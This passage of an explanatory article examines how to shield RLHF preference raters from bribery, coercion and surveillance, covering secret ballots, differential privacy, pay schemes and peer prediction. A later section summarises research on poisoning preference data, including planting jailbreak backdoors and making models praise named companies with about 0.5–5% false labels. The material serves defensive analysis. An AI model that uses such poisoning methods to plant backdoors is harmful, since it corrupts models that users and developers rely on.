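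The attack also can't show the briber whether Alice obeyed on the comparisons he cares about. The Italian attack doesn't have this limitation, because a ranked ballot contains the signature and the purchased vote together, so the coercer sees both or neither. Here, Alice could follow the coin flips on 490 comparisons and vote honestly on the ten about the briber's supplement. This would lower the total by about 10 if she agreed with half of his instructions on those ten, and by 20 at most, which is too little to detect against random variation of about 110. The briber can confirm only that she mostly obeyed. He would do better to bribe her on a large set of comparisons that all matter to him.

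### Limiting what the result reveals

The simplest protection is not to publish the counts. The coordinator could send them to the developer and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and the proof would apply to that fingerprint. A briber would then need a leak from the developer to learn the counts, but outsiders could no longer see the result that the proof confirms.

Limiting how many labels each rater contributes to a published batch also helps. With 24 near-even comparisons instead of 500, the pattern in the example shifts the total by only one standard deviation. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* proposes counting only some of the ballots, so that a voter can explain a missing vote by saying it was not among those counted. The paper anticipates the objection that this is undemocratic. That objection is weaker for preference labels, though the developer would be paying for labels it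 did not use.

Differential privacy provides a more general guarantee. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published output, and designers usually achieve it by adding random noise. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define a version that protects all of a rater's labels together. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one rater's labels, and let O be any set of possible outputs. A training method M meets the definition if

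Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely when Alice obeys as when she votes some other way. This ratio measures how strongly the output can support her claim that she obeyed.

The limit can also be expressed in money. Suppose the briber pays Alice $20 if the output passes a test of his choice. The guarantee means that obeying him changes her expected payment by at most $20 × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

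| ε | Highest likelihood ratio, e^ε | Most that Alice can expect to gain by obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 2.72 | $9.24 |
| 3 | 20.1 | $18.10 |
| 8 | 2,981 | $19.99 |

These are worst cases, and a real briber may learn less. The guarantee also assumes that he sees only the output. Differential privacy does not stop Alice from showing him her label, so MACI's key changes would still be needed.

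### What privacy costs in accuracy

The oldest way to add noise is randomized response, which flips some labels at random. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a version that keeps each label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, about 73% of labels stay unchanged.

To protect everything a rater submits, the method has to divide ε among all their labels. With ε = 3 and 50 labels, each label gets 0.06 and keeps its true value only 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in the trained reward model grows as each rater contributes more labels, although more data would normally reduce it.

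Adding noise to published counts has the same difficulty. A rater who answers 500 comparisons can change 500 counts by one vote each. With ε = 1, the standard Laplace method would add noise averaging 500 votes to every count, even though each panel has only 25 people.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add the noise during training. Their method computes the average direction in which each rater's labels would move the model, removes raters whose direction is far from the others', and adds noise to the average of the rest. This keeps any single rater from influencing the published model too strongly. However, the method may remove honest raters with unusual views.

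They tested it on a summarisation task with 1,800 raters, 50 labels per rater and a model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with those it wrote before RLHF. At ε = 8, the privately trained model won 63% of the comparisons. At ε = 3, it won only 39%, so the training made the model worse. The other private methods did no better. Although ε = 8 produced a useful model, it offers almost no guaranteed protection against a briber (see the $19.99 in the table).

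The paper's theoretical bound on the error is inversely proportional to both ε and the number of raters. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 without increasing the bound would therefore take eight times as many raters, or 14,400 in this experiment. This is a rough estimate because the bound relies on simplifying assumptions about the reward model.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies differential privacy only to reward model training. A language model trained on the reward model's scores is also protected, provided the developer does not use the private labels again. Cho and Sun find that privacy adds a separate term to the usual error. In tests on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF preference data, their method did better than existing private methods.

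A public proof would also have to cover the noise. Otherwise a dishonest coordinator could choose "random" noise that produced the result it wanted. Proving this is also slow. According to Liang and colleagues, the Confidential-DPproof system took 100 hours to certify private training of a model with only 41,000 parameters.

### Labelling never closes

Unlike an election, which has one closing time, a labelling platform collects data all year. MACI's reusable keys suit continuous collection, but the developer would still have to divide the labels into polls, and the best length for a poll is unclear. A rater needs enough time to escape a coercer and replace her label, while the developer wants results quickly. Liu and colleagues went through eight rounds of labelling and retraining for Skywork's first stage. If every round had waited for a week-long poll, the polls alone would have taken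 eight weeks.

Privacy also weakens with each model trained on a rater's labels, because the values of ε add up. If the labels contribute to twelve monthly models, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 12, which allows a likelihood ratio as high as about 163,000. A developer could set an annual limit on each rater's total ε, but would have to stop using a rater's labels once the total reached that limit.

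Developers also choose new questions based on earlier answers, which can hint at what those answers were. For example, Skywork's search finds eight pairs similar to a labeled pair, but only one if the reward model agrees with the human label with 90% confidence. If a pipeline sent these pairs to people instead of language models, a briber with a rater account might suddenly see eight questions about supplements and guess that somebody had given a surprising answer to an earlier question. The developer could prevent this by mixing in randomly chosen questions or fixing the whole list before a poll opens.

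### Researchers want individual labels

Counts show how much raters disagreed on a comparison but not who disagreed with whom. Suppose half the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. Every comparison between a short and a long answer will split almost evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. A developer with only the counts could not tell that two groups of users might each be happier with a different model.

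Xu and colleagues therefore want more datasets to include each annotator's labels, so that reward models can represent a range of preferences instead of a single score. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only the average of several annotators' scores, but the individual annotations were added later.

For binary choices, a list of individual labels reveals no more than a count if nothing links a rater's labels across comparisons. Adding a permanent identifier, even a random one, makes the Italian attack fully possible again. A briber who dictates a random pattern over 20 comparisons can search the dataset for a rater who gave those answers. If raters are split almost evenly on each comparison, an unbribed rater would match by chance about once in a million, so the briber would need only 20 comparisons instead of 500. Written explanations are also risky, because they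 could contain a phrase agreed with the briber.

Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem, because a briber can wait for the dataset. Training inside the proof could produce a model of several groups without publishing anyone's labels, and a developer who acts as coordinator could do the same privately. Outside researchers would then have to ask the developer to run their analyses.

### Paying for the released model's behaviour

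A briber may not need any information about the labels, because the model trained on them eventually becomes public. The supplement company could promise every rater a bonus if the released chatbot recommends the company's pills in more than 60% of its answers to 1,000 health questions. This is the collective bribe described for MACI polls, with the model's behaviour in place of the vote count. No voting system can hide that behaviour, because the developer collected the labels to change it.

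The bribe is less reliable than one tied to a poll. Months may pass before the release, and later training can undo or imitate the effect of the labels. A blockchain contract also needs someone trustworthy to report how the chatbot answered. As in a large poll, each rater's influence on the result is usually small.

One rater can have much more influence on a rare topic. If Alice is the only person who labels answers about Latvian tax law, the model's behaviour on that topic may reveal what she chose. An open reward model such as Skywork's makes her choice easier to infer, because anyone can download the model and score the exact pair of answers she judged.

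Rater-level differential privacy limits this risk too, since its guarantee covers anything the briber can learn from the model. It offers much less protection when many raters act together. With δ = 0, the ratio for g raters can be as high as e^(gε), which is about 148 for 50 raters even at ε = 0.1. A useful reward model has to change when many people change their answers, even if someone paid them to.

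### Where the proof stops

MACI's proof shows that the encrypted messages were counted correctly, but not that raters saw the texts listed in the poll. A developer could list one pair of texts and display another on the raters' screens. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each pair beforehand would let the raters' software detect this, unless the developer also controlled that software.

The developer could ignore the result of the count. A proof of training would prevent that, but someone would still have to show that the developer used the resulting reward model to train the chatbot. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a score came from a particular reward model, and tests it on Skywork models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and about two to five seconds to check.

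Proving a million scores at 206 seconds each would take six and a half years on one GPU. An auditor could instead wait until the developer had committed to all the scores, then ask for proofs of 500 chosen at random. Those proofs would take about 29 hours, and if 1% of the scores were false, the auditor would catch at least one more than 99% of the time. A developer who changed only a few dozen of the million scores would probably go undetected.

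VRMaaS also shows how a valid proof can support the wrong conclusion. It tests this by attaching an ordinary proof of computation to a score, then changing details such as the request or the model's identity. The ordinary proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution because it did not cover those details. VRMaaS includes them in its own proof and rejected the substitutions. It still does not prove that the original text was correctly converted into the reward model's numerical input, and it does not claim that the model is well trained or unbiased.

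The proof can also change the scores slightly, because it uses whole-number arithmetic that approximates the original calculation. Across the tested settings, the whole-number version of the reward model picked the same answer as the original in 93.5% to 99% of 200 comparisons. Agreement was lowest for the 1-billion-parameter model on the longest texts. A developer would have to use the whole-number version in training as well, or the proof would apply to scores that the chatbot never learned from.

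The last step is training the chatbot. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to verify the initial training of the largest models. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10%, but it lists thirteen open problems. For now, a developer can prove that it counted the raters' votes correctly, but not that it trained a frontier chatbot on them.

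## Paying and checking raters whose answers are secret

Labelling platforms, unlike elections, pay raters and check their work. Both usually depend on what a rater chose, so they can give a briber the evidence that MACI withholds. The checks may also give the employer a complete record of each rater's choices, which matters if the employer is pressuring the raters.

### How platforms check raters

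The most direct check is the gold question, a task with a known answer that the platform mixes in with ordinary ones. For example, one of the two responses being compared might recommend a fatal dose of a painkiller. A rater who prefers that response probably did not read it. Many preference questions have no right answer, so platforms also check how often each rater agrees with others who judged the same pair, and have reviewers reread a sample of the work.

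A platform can use these scores to give better raters more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a scheme by Hao and Duan that takes a weighted average of the labelers' feedback and shifts weight over time towards the most accurate labeler. A rater with low scores can lose money or the job. According to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*, Outlier's terms allow payment only after the company verifies that a task was done correctly. Outlier can also withhold pay while it investigates a violation, and close an account without notice. DeleteMe found no clear way to appeal.

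Removing raters changes the data too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filter may well have improved the data, but a developer who can choose a filter after seeing the votes can pick one that produces the result they want. In a MACI poll, the developer would have to fix the filtering rule beforehand, and the coordinator's proof would have to include it.

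A single unpopular label is weak evidence that a rater is careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the assumption behind most reward models, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a good rater will pick B 30% of the time. Only a pattern over many labels can distinguish that rater from a careless one. This suits a private system, because the employer can judge raters without seeing how they answered any particular question.

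### How a bonus becomes a receipt

Suppose Alice has agreed to favour a supplement company's pills in every comparison about supplements. One of these comparisons is a gold question, for which experts have already chosen B as the correct answer because A promises that the pills cure arthritis. The platform pays 40 cents per label and a 10-cent bonus for a correct gold answer. Alice votes for A and shows the briber that vote, but she can secretly replace it before the poll closes.

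| Alice's final vote | Her pay for this comparison | What the briber can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A, as promised | $0.40 | She kept the deal |
| B | $0.50 | She replaced her vote |

MACI hides the replacement, but an itemised pay statement reveals it.

The briber has little interest in gold labels themselves, since the developer may never use them for training, but he can use them as spot checks because Alice cannot tell gold questions from ordinary ones while she works. If five of her 50 supplement comparisons are gold and she obeys on a random half of the 50, the chance that she obeyed on all five is only about 2.5%, so the safest way to earn the bribe is to obey every time. The briber needs to know the correct answers, but a platform that shows raters their mistakes would give him those too.

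Bonuses for agreeing with other raters are more dangerous because they apply to the labels used to train the model. If the published count is 17 to 8 for answer B and the platform pays extra for voting with the majority, each of the 25 raters' pay statements reveals how that rater voted.

Alice could send the briber a doctored screenshot, but he would then ask her to log in while he watched. If the platform paid her through a public blockchain, he could look up the amount himself. Even a flat fee per label shows that she took part, so a coercer who ordered her to abstain could check whether she had obeyed.

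### Pooled pay, late pay and private scoring

A platform can hide individual bonuses by paying one total for many comparisons. Suppose Alice labels 200 comparisons in a pay period, and an honest rater sides with the majority 75% of the time. If Alice is honest, she should earn about 150 bonuses, with a standard deviation of about 6. Selling one label lowers her total by at most one bonus, too small a change for the briber to detect against that variation.

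The briber can detect a large purchase. If Alice sells 40 labels, and the majority is against the briber on all 40, her expected total falls to 120. If he paid only for totals below 135, he would be right more than 99% of the time. But he can't tell which questions she lost bonuses on. Alice could answer honestly about supplements and deliberately get about 30 easy questions wrong elsewhere, which would leave the developer with bad labels on other topics.

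Pooling also requires enough unrelated work. A team leader who controls Alice's assignments could give her only supplement questions for a week, so the platform would have to hold her bonus until she had labelled enough other comparisons.

Paying raters late does little by itself to prevent bribery, because a briber can wait for payday. It can also hurt raters a good deal. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (IrpiMedia, 2026) describes a European study in which Outlier workers earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% below the cost of living.

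A better arrangement would calculate raters' pay inside MACI's proof. No one appears to have built this, but it would be a modest extension of the vote count.

1. Before the poll, the developer commits to the gold answers and the pay rule by publishing a cryptographic hash of them.
2. Raters vote through MACI, with gold questions mixed in.
3. The coordinator decrypts the valid votes, compares them with the gold answers and adds up each rater's bonuses.
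4. The coordinator releases one payment per rater, with a proof that the committed rule and the valid votes produce that amount.

Checking labels against a list takes far less computation than training a reward model. Raters would also gain something they lack now, which is evidence that the platform did not invent their mistakes to underpay them. (A developer could still choose unfair gold answers.)

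Releasing only a total does not guarantee privacy, because under some pay rules the total reveals individual answers. Suppose the developer sets bonuses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cents on four gold questions. A total of 11 cents can only be 1 + 2 + 8, so Alice got the third question wrong and the others right. More simply, the developer could name only one gold question, the one whose answer it wants to learn. The rule would need equal bonuses and a minimum number of gold questions, and someone other than the developer would have to check it before the poll.

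A perfect score also reveals every gold answer. Paying the same bonus to everyone who reaches a certain mark would reveal less, but the mark itself could help a briber. If the platform in the earlier example paid a fixed bonus for 135 matches or more, the briber could use the bonus to check whether a rater had passed his test.

### Paying raters without known answers

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Each person's pay depends on how their answer relates to someone else's, and the designer chooses the payments so that honesty is the best policy when everyone else is honest. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives the condition formally. If Alice has observed y, and Bob honestly reports his own observation y_B, then for every false report r,

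E[S(y, y_B) | y] > E[S(r, y_B) | y]

where S is the payment and E[… | y] is its average given what Alice observed. Game theorists call this a strict equilibrium. It does not mean that honesty pays best when others lie.

Simply paying raters to agree can meet this condition and still fail badly. Suppose two answers to each prompt appear in random order. One is better, and a rater who reads both carefully picks it 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But two raters who pick whichever answer appears first always agree, without reading anything.

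In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that raters would reach without reading. Alice gains a point if she and Bob match on the same comparison. She loses a point if her answer to a second comparison matches Bob's answer to a third. The table gives the average pay per comparison at $1 a point.

| What Alice and Bob do | Matches on the same comparison | Matches across different comparisons | Pay for agreement alone | Pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh |
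|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 68% | 50% | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| Alice always picks the first answer, Bob reads | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Both always pick the first answer | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

Under this method, raters don't profit from always picking the first answer. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more than two possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Their correlated agreement mechanism gives credit for exact matches and for different answers that tend to occur together, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively or negatively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that learns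 this from the answers. They prove that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking.

*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes paying raters less for matching on a common answer. The reward for a match is inversely proportional to the square root of how often raters match on that answer. In the example, careful raters would earn an average of 1.17 units per comparison, compared with 1 unit for raters who always pick the first answer.

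The strategy in the last row of the table, picking the longer answer, is a problem for all these methods. It takes only a glance, and the choice varies from one comparison to the next just as an honest judgement would. It earns nearly three times as much as careful reading under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, and also earns more under the square root rule. The proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that raters have nothing to coordinate on except what they learn by doing the work. A platform could counter the strategy by taking the second and third comparisons only from pairs in which the longer answer appears in the same position. The shortcut would then earn nothing, but raters could switch to one the platform had not anticipated, such as picking the answer with more bullet points.

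Honest disagreement is harder to accommodate. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's result requires any two raters' opinions to be positively correlated. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer long answers and 20% always prefer short ones. An honest rater in the minority matches a random colleague 20% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time on different comparisons, and so loses 30 cents per comparison. A majority rater gains 30 cents, so minority raters would soon learn to pretend they prefer long answers.

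Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is less likely to penalize raters for holding minority opinions. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 20% choose the short answer and raters had predicted 10%, choosing it scores log(20/10), or 0.69. Choosing the long answer scores log(80/90), or −0.12. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions. The method needs no prior knowledge of how opinions correlate, but it doubles the number of questions and works best with large panels, which few preference datasets have.

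Bribery can make peer prediction pay raters less for honest answers than for dishonest ones. In the earlier example with 80%-accurate raters, a supplement company that always wants the worse answer might buy some of their votes. Once more than 37.5% of Alice's colleagues have sold their votes, she earns more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method by copying the bribed raters than by answering honestly. The company then doesn't need to bribe her, because the platform already pays her more to vote the way the company wants.

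Peer prediction is compatible with secrecy in one respect, because the coordinator already holds everyone's labels and could calculate the scores inside the proof without any gold answers. The scores would need pooling like other bonuses, since a briber with his own account might be the rater whose answers determine Alice's pay.

Recent research on peer prediction has mostly concerned theory or AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models and to produce training data for them, so it rewards models rather than human raters. It also addresses an old objection, that the proofs require everyone to start with the same beliefs, by showing that a large and diverse pool of participants can be enough. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scores that favour honesty even when participants care about something other than their average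 score, such as whether they reach a bonus threshold. No developer appears to have reported paying preference raters by peer prediction.

### Recording the rater at work

A recording of a rater's screen can reveal the rater's answers even if the pay rule hides them. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI about this kind of monitoring on Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* describes two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's partners included DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and Reversing.Works, which does technical investigations for workers.

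DiPLab and Reversing.Works had published a report on Outlier on 15 October. According to IrpiMedia, they interviewed 35 people and identified 16 tracking tools on the platform. The complaints mention up to 19. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that an analytics tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying an entire work session.

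The complainants also object to identity checks by Persona, a company that collects identity documents and videos of workers' faces. They call the checks invasive and say that Outlier repeats them without explanation. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) confirms that checks happen at sign-up and "at regular intervals", and that the company may keep the data for two years after a person last uses the service. Repeated checks are an obvious way to detect rented accounts, but that does not settle whether they are lawful.

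Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that they require consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reported them, the day after noyb filed them.

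Outlier acknowledges using a separate tool that captures the screen about once a minute on certain projects and sometimes records video, according to Popular AI's summary of its August 2026 notice. Scale AI says contributors switch this tool on themselves, but those who refuse cannot do paid work on projects that require it. The stated legal basis is the company's "legitimate interests" rather than consent. The company normally deletes the images after seven days but can keep video for 90. Other platforms do similar things. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows full-screen recording for quality assurance and limits access to designated staff.

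Receipt-freeness doesn't protect Alice from someone who has a replay of her session, because they don't need her to prove how she voted. The replay shows both the vote she cast to satisfy a briber and the later vote that replaced it, and perhaps her private key if she typed it. Still images can be nearly as informative. A rater who labels 200 pairs in an eight-hour day spends 2.4 minutes on each, so a screenshot every minute would show every pair at least twice, often with an answer already selected. An employee with access to the files could sell them to a briber.

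MACI lets raters partly avoid this monitoring, because a voter can post a message from any device. Alice could obey on the monitored computer and then send her replacement vote from her own phone. This would work only if she had her key on the phone and the platform's software did not control the phone. She would lose this option if the platform let raters sign votes only inside a recorded session.

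Data protection law lets European workers request copies of their personal data. According to the complaints, four Outlier workers did so between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. But if a platform did give Alice a replay of her own work, she could pass it to a briber as credible proof of how she voted. Denying raters their own data would be a poor solution. It would be safer not to record their votes at all and to monitor only the parts of the job where nobody is voting.

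### When the employer is the coercer

How well MACI protects a rater depends on who is pressuring them. A stranger offering money sees only what the rater shows him, but a team leader may have access to the rater's account. Under Scale AI's policy, a business partner that sets up a rater's account may be able to see and control the information in it. The platform sees the rater's work and can share it with the AI developer that commissioned it.

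| Who applies the pressure | If the AI developer is the coordinator | If the coordinator is independent |
|---|---|---|
| An outside briber | MACI protects the rater, unless someone at the developer helps the briber | MACI protects the rater, unless the coordinator helps the briber |
| A team leader | MACI protects a rater who controls her own key and can vote unobserved | The same |
| The labelling platform | MACI protects the rater only if the platform does not record her votes | The same |
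| The AI developer | No protection | Protection, if the developer has no other way to see or infer her votes |

MACI gives raters no protection from an employer who is also the coordinator. If a rater is ordered to vote a certain way and later replaces that vote, the employer can decrypt the replacement. Advertising such a system as "private voting" might even make raters more candid than is safe.

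An employer can instruct raters without coercing them. A labelling guideline might tell raters to prefer an answer that recommends seeing a doctor over one that guesses at a dose. The developer has hired them to apply this standard and knows what the resulting labels mean. By contrast, a team leader who secretly orders raters to favour the local government deceives the developer, which believes it is collecting the raters' own judgements.

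The distinction is harder to draw when the developer gives the order. Suppose it tells raters to mark down any answer that praises a competitor. The developer knows how the labels were produced, so it isn't deceived, but it would deceive the public if it then announced that independent experts preferred its model. A useful test is whether people would interpret the labels the same way if the developer published the instruction with them. The medical guideline passes easily. Raters have the strongest claim to secrecy when their employer says it wants their personal opinions, for example on which of two refusals is fairer.

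Pay can also influence answers when nobody tells raters what to prefer. IrpiMedia reports that Outlier workers told the researchers a task usually had a limit of about twenty minutes and that running over halved the pay. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows 7.2 minutes per task even without sleep. These terms encourage shortcuts such as picking the longer answer, and a secret ballot would not discourage them.

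### What an independent coordinator would need

An independent coordinator could hold the decryption key, send the developer only vote counts, and release one payment per rater. A rater could then disagree with the developer that employs her without it seeing her vote. But the developer would still decide who labels what. It could put her on a panel with 24 of its own staff and subtract their votes from the count to find hers, so the coordinator would also have to assign raters to comparisons at random.

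The developer could no longer see which rater had misunderstood a guideline, or follow up a suspicious run of answers from what might be a rented account. The coordinator could do some of this work instead, by sending a rater private corrections on practice questions or by removing accounts under a rule announced in advance. Detailed feedback is safer on practice questions because their answers never train the model, provided that raters know which questions are practice and a briber has no reason to care about them.

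The coordinator also needs reasons to stay independent. A company that relies on one AI developer for its income might hand over votes when that developer asks. Splitting the key among several parties, as CRISP does with its committee, would make this harder. The developer, an auditor and a raters' union could each hold a share, with any two shares needed to decrypt. The developer would then have to persuade one of the others to help it read Alice's vote. The auditor and the union could also read votes together without the developer, so raters would have to trust them not to misuse their shares. Calculating pay without reassembling the key would require slower joint computation.

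## How false labels change a model, and which aggregation rules withstand them

A secret ballot makes labels hard to buy because raters can't prove how they voted. But some raters will lie without being paid, because they want the model to favor their politics or recommend a product their family sells. How much harm they can do depends on how many false labels it takes to change a model and how the developer combines everyone's labels.

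### How few false labels it takes

In 2023 and 2024, several teams trained models on preference data they had deliberately corrupted. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Falsifying 0.5% of the labels, about 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy in the targeted situations from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy elsewhere held up even with 10% false labels. Corrupting the finished chatbot usually required about 5% false labels.

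In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) falsified 5% of the labels for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words), and its answers were longer than an uncorrupted model's in 73% of comparisons. The reward model became only one percentage point worse at telling safe answers from harmful ones.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, attempted something closer to what a supplement company might want, which was to make a model praise or criticise a named organisation such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. They added false pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data. Reward models of about 3 billion parameters then preferred the planted content to the answers people had originally chosen 80% to 95% of the time. One round of training on those scores often doubled how frequently the language model produced such content.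 (These attackers could write new answers, whereas most raters can only choose between the two they see.)

More recent results suggest that 0.5% is still enough to damage a reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and scored how well they recognised safe answers, from 0 to 100.

| Reward model | No false labels | 0.5% false | 5% false | 5% flipped at random |
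|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 83.1 | 71.8 | 92.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 86.9 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

Random errors hardly affected the models, but targeted false labels damaged them, so a developer cannot assume that a model that tolerates careless raters will also tolerate dishonest ones. A general quality test would probably have missed the damage, because the targeted labels left the models' scores on ordinary chat almost unchanged.

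Half a per cent of this dataset is about 510 labels, which one rater could produce in less than three days. But the researchers could falsify any label, whereas a rater sees only the pairs that the platform assigns. If the platform assigns pairs at random, someone whose accounts produce 2% of the labels would receive only about ten of the 510 pairs where a false label would do the most damage. The reward models were also small, and Shi and colleagues did not use them to train a chatbot. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as many false labels as corrupting the reward model.

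*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves limits on attacks that flip labels in direct preference optimization, for a simplified type of model. The number of labels an attacker must flip grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest labels pull training away from the attacker's goal. In some cases, its method can certify that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed. The paper also cites an earlier result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping existing ones must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset. Collecting more honest labels therefore helps, as long as the attacker's share does not grow with the dataset.

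### Raters who exaggerate

Most dishonest raters probably want a model that suits them better, rather than to wreck it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study such raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025.

In this setting, k raters each label n fixed pairs of answers. Every answer has a list of measurable features, such as its warmth or level of detail, and each rater has a private weight for every feature. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. An honest rater chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using her true weights. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights, because she expects the resulting model to please her more. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across raters.

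A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever the other raters do. The paper gives an example with two raters in which one can gain by lying. Suppose Alice cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Alice pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail.

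| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Alice | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to Bob | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value that Alice claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Alice's lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the winner from A to B, so Alice gains 0.25 and Bob loses 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to show that two existing methods for raters with differing preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises the total value to all raters, and the other maximises the value to whoever is worst off.

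Alice shows how strongly she feels by how consistently she chooses, not by entering a weight. If two answers differ by one unit of detail, a rater with a weight of 1 picks the more detailed one about 73% of the time, and a rater with a weight of 4 about 98% of the time. Alice can therefore exaggerate just by choosing more consistently than her real opinion justifies.

A single rater who exaggerates can make a nearly worthless answer beat a good one. In a simplified version of the paper's example, four raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and a fifth cares only about mentions of cats. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B is inaccurate and scores only 0.01 on mentions of cats, but it scores 1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the fifth rater falsely reports a weight of 4 for bullet points, answer B appears to beat answer A by 4.00 to 3.96, although answer B's true total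 is 0.01.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a case where exaggeration stops working. If raters can change only which answers they pick, and not how strong their preferences appear, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote, and the difference shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. Exaggeration is therefore most useful on close questions, where honest raters often pick different answers from one day to the next.

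### The price of removing every reason to lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any training method under which no rater can gain by lying produces, in the worst case, a policy k times worse than the best available one. Their proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and no voter can ever gain by lying, one fixed voter must decide every election.

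1. Turn an election into a labelling task with a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a possible answer. Each voter becomes a rater who values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at 0.99 and the others at almost nothing.
2. Run the training method on these raters' labels and declare the answer it selects the winner. If raters cannot gain by lying, neither can the voters, so the method also works as a strategyproof voting rule.
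3. By the theorem, this rule must either have a dictator or be limited to two candidates.
4. Suppose Alice is the dictator. She likes A best and B second, while the other four raters like B best and A least. The method selects A, with a total value of about 1, although B would have been worth 4.99.
5. If the rule is limited to two candidates, suppose that nobody likes either of them. The method then selects an answer worth almost nothing.

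Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. If five raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice, a random dictator picks an answer worth about 1, while the shared second choice is worth 4.95.

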